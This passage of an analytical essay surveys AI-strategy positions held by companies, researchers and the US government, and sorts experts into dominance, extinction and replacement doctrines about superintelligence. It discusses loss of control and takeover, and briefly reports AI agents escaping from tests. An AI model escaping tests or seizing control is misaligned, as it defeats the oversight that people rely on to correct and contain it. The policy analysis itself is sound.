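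The inference that Microsoft puts alignment first is weak, because it rests on the fact that the code is about how models should behave. A company could publish such a code and still think that treaties or defenses matter more. Microsoft was not among the six companies whose leaders signed the White House Accord.

The code also doesn't provide a way to make a model behave as it describes. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and writing down the right behavior doesn't ensure that a model will learn it, though Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that training on such documents can help. A model that always accepted human control would still be useful to someone planning a coup.

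### Bodies that changed position

OpenAI's stated position has moved further than any other company's. In 2023 it announced that it aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The plan depended on its own researchers, and OpenAI admitted that it might fail. By 2026 the company was asking for an international body able to slow development.

Amodei's view of China has changed too. Amadori and colleagues quote his earlier essays, in which he argued that democracies needed better AI than China to prevail and might turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage. The plan in his pacing essay includes an agreement with authoritarian governments, but only as far as democracies can verify it.

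MIRI changed its position earlier and more completely. It spent many years on the mathematics of alignment and now argues for stopping AI development, because it doesn't expect anyone to solve alignment in time.

The American government has mostly wavered between positions. Between September and November 2026, President Trump rejected guardrails, signed the White House Accord and then opposed global rules.

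The other changes have been toward coordination. One explanation is that people learned from seeing AI begin to speed up its own development and agents escape from tests. Another is that a company would lose less under an agreement binding every company than by stopping alone, so it would find such an agreement attractive to call for even if it didn't expect to get one. These explanations can be tested when a legislature is about to vote on a binding limit, because a company that has really changed its mind should support it.

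### Three doctrines

Amadori and colleagues sorted experts in September 2025 by what they expect to happen instead of by what they would fix first.

- In the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds superintelligence gains overwhelming power over everyone else and keeps control of the system.
- In the extinction doctrine, people lose control of superintelligence, which leads to human extinction or permanent disempowerment.
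- In the replacement doctrine, AI takes over many human tasks but doesn't overturn the economy or the balance of power. Its supporters range from enthusiasts to people who worry about unemployment, manipulation and concentrated wealth.

People in both the dominance and extinction camps think that superintelligence may come soon, that AI will speed up AI research, and that nobody could contain a system that had escaped control. They disagree mainly about how hard alignment is, and therefore about whether researchers will learn to control superintelligence in time.

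This sorting shows what people think the winner of a race would get, which sorting by bottleneck does not. Sorted by bottleneck, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Google DeepMind both count as alignment-first, because their plans fail if alignment fails. But Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive, and wants the United States to offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. DeepMind's plan doesn't call for anyone to dominate, so a rival government would have far more reason to sabotage Aschenbrenner's project.

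People who choose the same route for different reasons can also hold different doctrines. Buterin favors defense, as do Narayanan and Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did, which places them in the replacement doctrine (an inference from their essay). Buterin takes superintelligence seriously and wants defenses partly in case it arrives. Strong evidence of an approaching intelligence explosion should therefore change Narayanan and Kapoor's strategy much more than his.

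The American government doesn't clearly put any of the three strategies first. Its insistence on keeping a lead in AI resembles the dominance doctrine, but this is an inference, since officials may want the lead for ordinary commercial reasons.

However, the doctrines don't show what people would do. MIRI, the AI Futures Project and Greenblatt all take loss of control very seriously, yet MIRI wants a halt, the AI Futures Project wants a managed slowdown, and Greenblatt wants most effort to go into work inside companies. They disagree largely about what governments will accept and how long a deal would last, which a taxonomy of expected outcomes doesn't cover.

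Some people also fit more than one doctrine, and Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are porous and that many experts hedge. They quote Hendrycks and his co-authors in support of the dominance doctrine, for comparing the only country with superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs, and in support of the extinction doctrine, for arguing that an all-out race would probably lead to loss of control. The two beliefs are compatible, and together they give every country a reason to stop its rivals from trying to build superintelligence, which is the basis of the deterrence that Hendrycks favors.
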